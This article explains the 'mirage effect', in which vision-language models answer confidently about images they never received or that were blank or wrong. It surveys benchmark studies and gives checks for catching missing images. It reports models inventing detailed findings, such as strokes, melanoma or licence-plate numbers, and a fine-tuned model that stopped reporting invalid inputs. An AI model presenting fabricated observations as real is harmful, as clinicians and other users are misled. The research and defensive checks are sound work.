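# How multimodal AI systems can detect a missing image and decline to answer or ask for it

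## What happens when a model is asked about an image it did not receive

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read invoices, describe photographs, interpret medical scans and operate software from screenshots, and they assume that the image has reached the model. Sometimes it has not, and many VLMs answer anyway. They describe a scan or document they did not receive, in the same tone they use for real ones, and draw conclusions from that description. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) called this the mirage effect in *Mirage*. Later researchers also used "mirage" for answers that treat a blank or unrelated image as the one the user asked about.

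### How an image reaches the model and how it gets lost

A typical VLM cuts the image into small square patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. A smaller network, the projector, converts the patch tokens into the format the language model uses for pieces of text. The converted tokens join the tokens of the question in one sequence, and the language model produces its answer from that sequence. A few designs instead feed the image in through separate connections known as cross-attention. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision works this way, and it also produced mirages on 70.6% of the invalid inputs that Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave it in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*.

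When no image arrives, the sequence contains only the question. A language model can process that like any other text, and nothing in the basic architecture raises an error. A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes an image, and its wording is the same whether or not an X-ray came with it.

Asadi and colleagues mention that images can go missing when a user forgets the attachment, an upload fails, or the image field is left empty in a pipeline that uses an API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another). They also mention agentic workflows, in which several models and programs pass work along and one of them can drop the file. A file can also arrive damaged or in a format that the receiving software cannot decode. The software may then stop with an error, send the model only the question, or substitute an empty frame.

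In other cases the model receives the wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues give the examples of a misrouted study, where a hospital system delivers another patient's scan, and a stale screenshot, where an agent works from a picture of a screen that has since changed. They also point out that such errors spread far because whoever checks a radiology report or an extracted invoice field, if anyone does, usually has not seen what the model received. Any warning would therefore have to appear in the output itself.

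### Four kinds of invalid input

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient's chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The request is invalid if it contains no image (an absent image), an all-black frame (a blank image), another patient's chest X-ray (an in-domain wrong image), or a photograph of a receipt (an out-of-domain wrong image).

These cases need different checks. Software can detect an absent image by counting attachments, and a blank one by measuring how much the pixels vary. Detecting a receipt sent in place of an X-ray requires comparing the picture with the question. Another patient's X-ray is much harder to detect because it has the right format and anatomy, and may even support a reasonable answer. If nothing in the pixels shows that it belongs to someone else, only outside information, such as a patient identifier, can reveal the swap.

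Ahmed and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they built their test set. They count an in-domain wrong image as invalid only if it does not show what the question asks about, which people find hard to judge. Their two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to in-domain wrong images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

Their examples come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When given a black frame and asked where the colon was most prominent, the model said the upper right quadrant. When shown the wrong medical image and asked about bright white structures forming an X, it said they were probably the vertebral bodies of the spine. When asked about a colonoscopy lesion and shown an image from another domain, it picked "dome-shaped elevation" from the list of options.

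Before any corrective training, this model produced mirages on 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of in-domain wrong images and 23.7% of out-of-domain wrong images. The rate is probably highest for blank images partly because of the scoring. A response to a wrong image doesn't count as a mirage if it describes what that image shows, but a blank image has nothing to describe, so almost any substantive answer to it counts. This rule is sensible for studying whether a model uses the images it receives, but it is lenient from the user's side, because an accurate description of one patient's X-ray is still a serious error if it ends up in another patient's file.

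### How a mirage differs from a hallucination

Hallucination usually means that a model adds false details to a task whose premises are sound, such as a made-up citation in an essay or a dog reported in a real street photograph that contains no dog. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from a mirage, in which the whole answer rests on an image that nobody supplied. They base the distinction on the epistemic frame, roughly the assumptions about what evidence is available, which is valid in a hallucination but false in a mirage.

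A mirage can be harder to detect than an invented object in a real photograph. Someone who has the photograph can check it and see that there is no dog, but a mirage may contain no false statements. A model asked about a fracture in an X-ray it never received may answer that there is none, and the patient may in fact have no fracture. Accuracy scores do not expose the problem, because models can answer many test questions correctly from the wording alone. Benchmarks for object hallucination do not expose it either. POPE, a widely used one, asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, and it always supplies the picture.

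*Mirage Probes* (2026) defines mirage behaviour formally. For a model M, an image x and a question q, M(x, q) is the answer with the image and M(∅, q) is the answer without it. Mirage behaviour occurs when M(∅, q) reads as an answer grounded in an image. The paper also applies the label to answers that the model gives with the proper image in place, because a model may rely on the text even then. Nobody can observe that reliance from the output alone, so *Mirage Probes* infers it by comparing the two answers. The wider label is therefore a proxy, and it is much less secure than a direct test in which the experimenter knows that there was no image.

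### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built such a test, called Phantom-0. It consists of 200 open-ended questions about images that are not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. The categories include chest X-rays, histology slides, licence plates, newspapers, circuit diagrams, paintings and satellite views. The researchers sent the questions as plain text, with no system prompt and no hint that anything was missing. When a question could pass for general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer based on the image.

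GPT-5 classified each response by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average across the categories.

The answers could be very specific. When asked to look for signs of a stroke in an MRI scan, Gemini 3 Pro named the type of scan, reported a large bright area in the left half of the brain, placed it in the territory of the middle cerebral artery and concluded that the patient had an acute infarction. When asked for the number on a licence plate, the same model answered BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. Different models also gave different answers to the same question. For one histology question, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude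 Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and each described the textbook features of the tissue it named.

The 60% figure may be too high or too low, because the judge did not apply the full definition of a mirage. The definition requires that the model describe an image, but the judge looked only for an admission or a hedge. A vague general answer that described nothing would therefore count as a mirage, while an invented scan with a cautious remark at the end would not. The first error raises the rate and the second lowers it, and it is hard to say which is larger. The category results are also coarse, because with ten questions in a category, a single answer moves the rate by ten points. The overall finding still seems sound. The failure is far too common to be explained by a few ambiguous replies, and the 20 responses printed in the paper are hard to read charitably.

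The researchers queried the models through APIs, and they noticed that the companies' own chat applications acknowledged a missing image more often. They suspect that the applications contain additional safeguards. Phantom-0 may therefore overstate how often chat users get answers about images the model did not receive. Its test conditions are closer to those of a hospital or company that builds its own product on the API.

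### The skew towards serious disease

In a separate test, the same researchers examined what kind of diagnosis a model gives when it receives no image. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request with 200 different random seeds (numbers that control the randomness in the model's output) and tallied the diagnoses.

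The most frequent results included "normal" and a residual category for replies that acknowledged the missing image, declined for safety reasons or were empty. But diseases, taken together, clearly outnumbered both. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. Several of the invented diagnoses would have required immediate follow-up if a clinician had believed them.

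The prompt in this test falsely told the model that one image was attached. Asadi and colleagues included this line to imitate the metadata that some interfaces send with real images, and they found elsewhere that such a line alone sharply raises mirage rates. The experiment therefore shows what Gemini 3 Pro tends to produce once it proceeds as if an image were there, but not how often it invents a melanoma when a user simply forgets to attach an image. The nearest real case is an application that records an upload and passes that record to the model but loses the file, which seems plausible.

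The skew may also not hold for other models, since the test covered only one. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on a chest X-ray question in Phantom-0, reporting clear lungs, a normal heart outline and no acute abnormality. A false all-clear may be the more dangerous error, because it gives nobody a reason to look again.

### Three definitions of the mirage rate

Three of these studies report a "mirage rate", but each divides by a different total. Asadi and colleagues divide by the number of questions, none of which has an image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) divides by all records in its test set, including the valid ones. Ahmed and colleagues divide by only the invalid inputs.

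| Study | Invalid inputs in the test | Total it divides by | Highest possible rate | Rates for unmodified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | Absent | All questions, every one without an image | 100% | Above 60% on average |
| Miah and colleagues | Blank, in-domain wrong, out-of-domain wrong | All records, 75% of them invalid | 75% | 57.3% to 75.0% (14 models) |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Blank, in-domain wrong, out-of-domain wrong | Invalid inputs only | 100% | 45.0% to 88.2% (10 models) |

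The definition of Miah and colleagues needs the most care. They show each question with its proper image, a black image, an in-domain wrong image and an out-of-domain wrong image, in equal numbers, so exactly three quarters of their records are invalid. A system that answers everything scores 75%, and that is the worst possible result. To find the share of invalid inputs that get through, one divides by 0.75:

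share of invalid inputs that pass = mirage rate ÷ 0.75

Their detector, a program that compares the image and question before the model answers, has a mirage rate of 7.5%, which means it lets through 10% of the invalid inputs (7.5 ÷ 0.75 = 10). Both figures count inputs that the detector passes on, and the model might still decline some of them.

The paper's mirage rate measures the risk that a random incoming request has a missing or wrong image and gets past the detector. That is reasonable to measure, but it depends on how common such requests are. Suppose one request in a hundred has a missing or wrong image, in the same mixture as in the test set. The same detector would still pass 10% of those, so its mirage rate would fall to 0.1% even though the detector was no better.

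The conversion also raises the figures for unmodified models. Miah and colleagues report 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4, which look similar to the Phantom-0 figures. As shares of the invalid inputs, they are 76.4%, 91.9% and 96.8%.

Studies can disagree widely even when they use the same denominator. Miah and colleagues report a rate of 73.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is 98.3% of invalid inputs. Ahmed and colleagues, who share several authors with that study and use a similar set of ten domains, report 45.0% for the same model. Much of the gap comes from the judge, which in the earlier study checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty. In the later study, the judge also read a caption of the image the model had received, so it could count an accurate description of the wrong image as acceptable. When Ahmed and colleagues switched to a judge that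 read only the response, none of their unmodified models scored below 70.0%.

They also compared both judges with human labels on 420 responses. Both judges caught about 96% of the responses that people labeled mirages, but people agreed with only about 60% of the mirages reported by the caption-reading judge and 48% of those reported by the response-only judge. The mirage rates from either judge are therefore likely too high for tests with wrong images. This is less of a problem for Phantom-0, which has no wrong images that a model could describe correctly.

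The two studies with blank and wrong images did not test requests with no image, and Phantom-0 tested only requests with no image. A black frame still adds patch tokens to the sequence and an absent image adds none, so a rate measured for one should not be used as an estimate for the other.

### Results for newer models

The models in Phantom-0 date from 2025, so later models may behave differently. Newer models are not reliably better, though, since Asadi and colleagues saw higher average rates in some recent versions than in their predecessors. Larger models did somewhat better within one family. Ahmed and colleagues measured rates of 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% for the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

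*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the latest models. It tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory images such as gels, spectra and micrographs. The researchers had removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone. When they asked every question again without the images, the models cited the missing evidence and withheld an answer in 2,888 of 31,248 responses (9.2%).

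The remaining 90.8% mixes mirages with empty outputs, technical errors, general refusals and answers that reasoned from clues in the text without describing any image, so it is not a mirage rate. The prompt also pushed the models towards an answer by telling them to read the question and images carefully and give the correct answer. Han and colleagues warn against treating every missing acknowledgement as a hallucination. They also found that the acknowledgement rate varied widely between models, so the 9.2% describes the group rather than any particular model. Even so, it is low for models this recent. A Phantom-0 result for the GPT-6 generation would be more informative, but none seems to have appeared.

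In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, four tasks with two inputs and withheld one of the inputs. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from the plot summary without the poster, or from the poster without the summary. Each model stated whether its evidence was sufficient and what it would answer if it had both inputs. The researchers then supplied the missing input. In the film task, this changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median combination of model and condition. The models' median predicted rate of change did not exceed 9.6% on any task.

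This is not a mirage rate either, because the prompts in the film task never mentioned the withheld input, so the models had no false premise to accept, and in half the cases the missing part was the text. The prompt also said that repeating the current answer was normal if the other input would add nothing, which may have encouraged models to predict no change. Javadov and colleagues tested new wordings on two of the models. One wording omitted that remark and raised the median predicted change in the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the new wordings, the actual change still exceeded the predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons. The models rarely called their evidence insufficient, but they were often right when they did.

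## Why models answer without the image

Ordinary training does little to teach a VLM to detect a missing image. Ahmed and colleagues formalize this explanation in two propositions. The first gives the training penalty for ignoring images altogether. The second covers requests with an absent or wrong image, which do not appear in ordinary training data.

### The cost of ignoring the image

Developers train a VLM on examples that each contain an image, a question and the correct answer. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the loss for that example is the negative logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

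Write V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer. A model that uses both the image and the question can get its average loss down to H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows both. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the question. According to Proposition 1, the gap between the two is

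H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

If a model is asked whether X-rays show a fracture, and the answer is "no" in 90% of the training examples, a model that ignores the X-rays does best by always giving "no" a probability of 90%. Its average loss is then −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A model that uses the X-rays can at best reach zero, so using them lowers the loss by at most 0.47 bits per question, and by less if they leave some doubt. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the reduction can reach 1 bit, the maximum for any yes/no question.

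The proof starts from the fact that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. This exactly determines the best possible model with images and the best possible model without them, and subtracting their losses gives the result. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and it applies to the average over all possible examples, not to a finite training set.

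The proposition shows that a low loss does not prove that a model uses its images, but, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training produces a model that ignores them. They hypothesize that training might do so because the language model inside a VLM has already learned a great deal from text, so it can predict many answers early in training and leave little error for the visual part to learn from. The proof does not depend on this hypothesis.

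Nor is 0.47 bits necessarily negligible. Over millions of examples it gives the model a real incentive to look, and VLMs clearly do learn to use images for some tasks. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions from ten domains to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On questions about microscope images, it was 57% without and 60% with. (These averages cover only questions for which a model gave a usable answer both times.)

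The models also asked for the image, or noted its absence, far more often in the document questions (43% of responses) than in the microscopy questions (almost none). This difference is consistent with models learning to depend on the image where the text is uninformative, but it gives Proposition 1 little support because question format may also explain it. The microscopy questions were all multiple choice, while almost all the document questions were open-ended, and a list of options may make models more likely to answer. Within each format, the link between needing the image and noting its absence was close to zero.

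### What ordinary training leaves out

Even a model that reads every training image perfectly may invent one when it receives none. If every question in the training data comes with an image that it is about, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with an absent, blank or wrong image. Two models that behave identically on valid inputs therefore have the same loss, even if one declines every invalid input and the other answers them all. Ahmed and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2, and it follows almost immediately from the premise.

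The model still has to produce some response to an invalid input. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p(a | q, ∅) is the probability of answer a when question q comes without an image, and p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of how likely image v is for that question. If this estimate is much higher for one image than for all the others, the result is close to the answer the model would give for that image, and the invented scan is the one with the highest estimate.

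They assume this averaging rather than derive it from the training process. They also assume that photographs and scans enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses tend towards serious disease. This is plausible but fits less well with GPT-5's invention of a normal result for a chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro's range of diagnoses over 200 attempts also looks more like draws from many likely images than repeated answers about a single one.

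The premise about the data is also idealised. Some public datasets contain visual questions that their images cannot answer, such as VizWiz, which collects questions from blind people. Frontier models sometimes respond that an image is missing, so their training may well have included examples of this. The language model inside a VLM also learned from text before it received any images. That text presumably included exam questions and medical reports that refer to figures not reproduced with them, where the correct continuation is the answer. If so, some of the habit of answering without an image may predate the multimodal training that Proposition 2 describes.

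Proposition 2 nevertheless explains how an answer about an invented image can so often be correct. If the model's estimate of the likely images is accurate, the average in the formula equals p(a | q), the best prediction anyone can make from the question alone. The model would write as if it had an image, but its accuracy would depend on how much the question reveals about the answer.

### How much accuracy survives without images

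Asadi and colleagues measured this with the mirage score, a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images or video frames were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

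The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all had yes/no answers, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even though it used nothing from the text.

Correcting for random guessing has a smaller but still substantial effect on MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of these questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing scores 22.0%, and after subtracting that from both figures, GPT-5.1 kept 55% of its advantage over chance without the images.

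Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Other figures in their paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, it answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 percentage points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Either way, the models differ too much for the 70 to 80% average to be a reliable estimate for any one of them.

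The prompts for five of the six benchmarks required models to select exactly one answer, and the VQA-RAD prompt asked for one to three words, so a high mirage score also does not mean that a model would answer if it were free to decline. The test measures how much the text reveals about the answers when a model has to respond. Phantom-0 is the test of how often models answer without being required to.

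Text can reveal a lot about the answer even when a question seems to need an image. This happened during the construction of *MicroVQA* (2025), a benchmark for which twelve biologists wrote questions about microscope images and a language model turned them into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 93% of these correctly without the images. It could rule out many wrong options using general biology, and others were noticeably vaguer than the right one. The researchers then used an automated loop in which one model answered a question and explained its strategy, and another rewrote the question to defeat that strategy. This made the questions much harder, but GPT-5.1's result shows that some clues remained.

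Some of the clues may come from training data, which may have included the questions because they are public. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to those benchmarks. *Mirage Probes* also lists textual expectations, regularities in datasets and unsupported assumptions about the image as possible sources of answers given without the image.

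### Guess mode and mirage mode

To test whether a question needs its image, researchers often remove the image, tell the model it is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues call this guess mode. In mirage mode, they send the same question without the image and do not mention that it is missing. They compared the two modes on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, using GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. Mirage mode did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subject categories, guess mode did better in five, and the two tied in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the question when the missing image is acknowledged, and that it also draws on hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if there were an image.

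The formula in Proposition 2 suggests that an invented image adds no information to the question and what the model already knows, so answering from it cannot beat the best possible guess from the text. If guess mode scores lower, the instruction to guess must be keeping the model from using some of what it knows.

The cause is unclear because the instruction revealed that the image was missing and also asked for a best guess "based on your knowledge" and a written reason. Either request could have changed how the model chose among the options. The experiment covered one model and one wording. Testing several wordings, including one that only mentioned the missing image, would have separated these effects. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

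It is more certain that a benchmark designer who asks GPT-5.1 to guess, and discards the questions it gets right, will still keep some questions that the same model can answer from the text.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA without the X-rays. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. On held-out questions, the model outperformed every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled the reference explanations and described X-rays it could not see.

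The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions. It must have learned from the fine-tuning examples which options tend to be correct. The way the benchmark was made helps explain how. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee et al., 2025) describes using GPT-4o to turn radiology reports into questions with one right and three wrong options. Nearly three quarters of the questions ask which finding is present or absent, and some findings are much more common than others. GPT-4o may also have written the wrong options in patterns that another model could learn. Radiologists reviewed samples for clinical quality, clear explanations, factual correctness and fit with the image, but a question can pass all four checks and still be answerable from its text alone.

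The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. The readers were three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.27%. The text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions written in the same style. The residents had not, and neither had the frontier models, as far as the paper indicates. The result shows that a model can get a very high score on this benchmark without seeing an X-ray. It does not show that a small language model knows more radiology than a doctor, or that the frontier models ignored the X-rays.

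Models with no such preparation also do well. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% on ReXVQA questions without the image and 74% with it. Chance is 25%, so most of their advantage over chance on this benchmark came from the text.

### B-Clean and its selection effect

Asadi and colleagues proposed B-Clean, a method for comparing models more fairly. The researcher runs every candidate model on the benchmark without images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then tests all the candidates on the remaining questions with the images restored. The researcher can also train a text-only model and remove the questions it can answer.

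They applied the method, without the optional step, to three benchmarks with three candidate models. It kept only 23 to 26% of the questions. The last three columns show each model's accuracy with images, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (24.7%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
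| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (25.7%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23.0%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removes questions that models guess correctly by luck as well as those they can answer from the text. If three models guessed independently and at random on five-option questions, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the questions. B-Clean would then delete almost half of a benchmark even if the text gave no clues to the answers. The 77% removed from MicroVQA is well above that level, so the text does help, but the share of questions that do not need their images is much lower than 77%.

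Ahmed and colleagues tested the same rule on their own questions with five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but would have flagged 69.9% if the models had guessed randomly and independently. The observed share was probably lower because models sometimes declined or returned nothing and tended to make the same mistakes. With this many models, the rule is almost uninformative for multiple-choice questions. It is more informative for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and it flagged 17.5% of those.

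Every candidate got the remaining questions wrong from the text alone, so the set also favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. In an example from *MicroVQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook stress granules in an electron microscope image for ribosomes, possibly because ribosomes are so common in the literature. If models without the image also chose ribosomes, B-Clean would keep the question, and a model that saw the image but still relied on the text would get it wrong.

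A model that ignored every image and always repeated its text-only answer would score zero on the cleaned benchmark. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The low score could also be bad luck, since GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly and a random guesser would do that badly about once in twenty attempts. Either way, the fall from 61.5% does not measure how much of the original score came from the text. Many of the removed questions were probably also easier in other ways, such as needing less specialised biology.

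Rewriting MicroVQA had a similar side effect. Accuracy fell for all the models tested, but most for GPT-4o, which had done the rewriting and helped to pick out the weak questions. GPT-4o lost 41.2% of its earlier accuracy, compared with 35.3% for o1, which had no part in the process.

Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are only meaningful for comparing the candidate models with one another, and that the method may leave some compromised questions in place. Even the comparison can be unfair, because a model that declines whenever the image is missing gives no correct text-only answers. None of its own shortcuts are removed, but it may still use them once an image is attached. The rankings also changed little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro, by about five questions, and on MedXpertQA-MM,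 by about ten.

### Accuracy can rise while the failure gets worse

Benchmark accuracy does not show whether a system will notice a missing image, because the score comes from questions with their images attached. Cleaning the benchmark does not change this. A model that read every image in the test correctly could still describe an image that wasn't there when an upload failed.

Ahmed and colleagues observed accuracy and mirages rising together. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid examples, in which each question came with its proper image and correct answer. Accuracy on valid questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. The mirage rate, as a share of invalid inputs, rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Before the fine-tuning, the model had often acknowledged a wrong image or described what it actually showed, but afterwards it almost never did. (Their method for reducing mirages adds invalid inputs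 to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response.)

The increase may partly reflect a change in style. The correct answers in the training data were typically about three tokens (words or pieces of words) long, too short to mention a problem with the image. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9% without any training. The fine-tuned model may therefore still have some ability to recognise an invalid input but no longer report it. A user would see the same confident answer whether or not the model recognised the problem, and a buyer who compared the two versions by accuracy would choose the fine-tuned one, which almost never reports a problem.

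## Checking that an image arrived and can be read

An application that sends requests to a VLM has information the model lacks. It can check whether the user uploaded a file, whether the file opens, and, in a hospital, whether it matches the scan the doctor ordered. Ordinary software can run these checks and stop many invalid requests before the model runs. The order matters because each check depends on the earlier ones succeeding.

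### Counting the images

A request to a typical API is a list of parts, each containing text or an image. The first check is to compare the number of image parts with the number expected. The developer has to build this check because the API accepts requests without images. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, allows the whole input to be plain text. It also marks both fields that can hold the picture in an image part, a file identifier and a URL, as optional. The server may still reject an image part with both fields empty, but if the application drops the whole part, the server receives a valid text-only request.

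The expected number of images should come from the interface or workflow, such as a form with a required upload field or an order for two views of a wrist. The wording of the question is a poorer guide. A filter that looked for the word "X-ray" would block both "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?", which implies an image, and "What does a fracture look like on an X-ray?", which does not. A user might also write "this X-ray" above the pasted text of a radiologist's report. Other questions need an image without mentioning one, as some of the Phantom-0 questions originally did.

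"This X-ray" may also refer to an image from earlier in the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude can use every image from earlier turns, but each request has to resend the full conversation history. An application that trims old messages to save space can delete the X-ray but keep the questions about it. The count should cover the whole conversation and run after any trimming.

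The application should also use this final count, not its upload record, when telling the model how many images it has, because a false count makes mirages more likely.

### Downloading and decoding the file

Developers can supply an image as a URL, as data inside the request, or as the identifier of an uploaded file, according to OpenAI's *Images and vision*. If the provider cannot obtain or read the image, it normally returns an error. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists 18 error codes for failed responses, 14 of which concern images, including `failed_to_download_image`, `image_file_not_found`, `image_parse_error` and `empty_image_file`. Anthropic returns a 404 error if a file identifier does not exist and a 400 error if the file is the wrong type for its place in the request.

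None of OpenAI's error codes covers a request that asks about an image but doesn't include one. A black image isn't clearly covered either, since `empty_image_file` presumably refers to a file with no data.

The error codes that users report also vary. In *Responses API image upload error (worked before)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a failed download has the code `invalid_value`. In *API ISSUE*, another post there, a download timeout has the code `invalid_image_url`. An application should therefore treat any error on an image request as a failure to answer, whatever the code. The worst response would be to retry without the image just to give the user a reply, because that would replace a clear error with a likely mirage.

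Some losses cause no error. According to Anthropic, Amazon's Converse API extracted only the text from PDFs unless the developer turned on citations, so Claude never received the charts and pictures. Anthropic said it was working to address this known constraint, so it may no longer apply. An image can also arrive with some of its content missing. Anthropic uses only the first frame of an animation, and OpenAI's "low" detail setting reduces an image to 512 by 512 pixels, which could erase a hairline fracture.

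The application can catch damaged files by opening them before it sends them. It should decode all the pixels, because a file that lost its second half may still have a valid header with the right dimensions, and some decoders fill the missing part with grey. Decoding also catches a common problem with URLs, where the download succeeds but returns a login page instead of an image.

### Comparing size and checksum

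A file can decode properly and still differ from the sender's copy. To detect this, the sender computes a checksum, a short code derived from all the bytes in the file, and the receiver computes it again and compares the two. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit gives a completely different code. Comparing file sizes is quicker, but it misses changes that leave the size the same.

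A matching checksum shows only that the two copies are identical, so if a scanner saved a black frame, a copy of that frame will match. A different checksum doesn't prove that the picture is different, since resizing an image or converting it to another format also changes the checksum. When Miah and colleagues chose wrong images from the same domain, they used an older checksum, MD5, to avoid pairing a question with a copy of its own image. They acknowledge that some of the chosen images may still overlap in content with the right ones, which a checksum cannot reveal.

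### Matching the image to the order

Medical scans usually come as DICOM files. DICOM is the standard format for medical imaging, and its files combine the pixels with a header of labelled fields about the patient and the scan. Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray of a patient's left wrist and the system retrieves this file:

| DICOM field | Order | File |
|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | 48213 | 48213 |
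| Accession Number (identifies the imaging order) | A1057 | A0912 |
| Modality (type of scan) | DX (digital X-ray) | DX |
| Body Part Examined | Wrist | Wrist |
| Laterality | Left | Left |

Suppose the patient, scan type and body part all match, but the accession number belongs to last year's X-ray. A check on the patient's identity alone would pass the old image. The software should stop and report which field differs.

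The application has to verify the patient's identity before it prepares the image for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic accept PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF images, so a developer must first convert a DICOM file, and the converted copy usually lacks the header. Anthropic also states that Claude receives no metadata from images. Telling the model to verify the identity would therefore be useless unless the patient's name or number appears in the picture itself.

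The header can also be wrong. If a technician selects the wrong patient on the scanner, the file and the order will agree even though the X-ray shows someone else. The Body Part Examined field may be empty or inaccurate, so a strict match on it will reject some valid scans.

Other applications can use similar checks, such as comparing a screenshot's timestamp with the time of the agent's last action. A file identifier alone is weak evidence that the right image arrived. Anthropic lets every API key in a workspace use the files uploaded there, so an identifier that points to the wrong image in the same workspace causes no error.

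### The pixel gate

Miah and colleagues use a gate to filter out blank and noisy images before their detector compares the image with the question. The gate converts the image to greyscale and computes three statistics.

The standard deviation measures how much the pixel values differ from their average. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), it is 0 for any uniform image and 127.5 for an image that is half black and half white.

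To compute the coefficient of variation, the software divides the image into patches, computes the pixel variance in each, and divides the standard deviation of those variances by their mean. A photograph with smooth sky above detailed trees gets a high value. Random noise gets a value near zero because every patch is about equally rough, so this statistic can flag noise whose pixel values have a high standard deviation.

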